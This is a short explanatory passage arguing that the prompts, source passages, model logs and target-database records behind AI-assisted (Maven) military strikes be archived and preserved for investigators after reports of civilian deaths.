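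The text behind a target package takes up little storage, so space is a poor reason not to keep it. US forces had carried out about 13,500 strikes in Iran, almost all with Maven's support, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. If each strike involved 100,000 tokens of prompts, passages and drafts, at roughly four characters per token, the archive would take up about 5.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Images and video would need far more space.

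Secrecy is a better objection, because an archive that links every target to its sources would be extremely valuable to an enemy. Officers might also stop typing their doubts into the software if they expected a prosecutor to read them. Allowing only investigators to see the archive would reduce both problems.

The same article criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A smaller step would be an automatic order to preserve the records as soon as a credible report of civilian deaths arrives. The order should cover the target database as well as the model's logs, because an analyst who corrects a wrong entry the next morning could otherwise erase the version that the model and the commander used.
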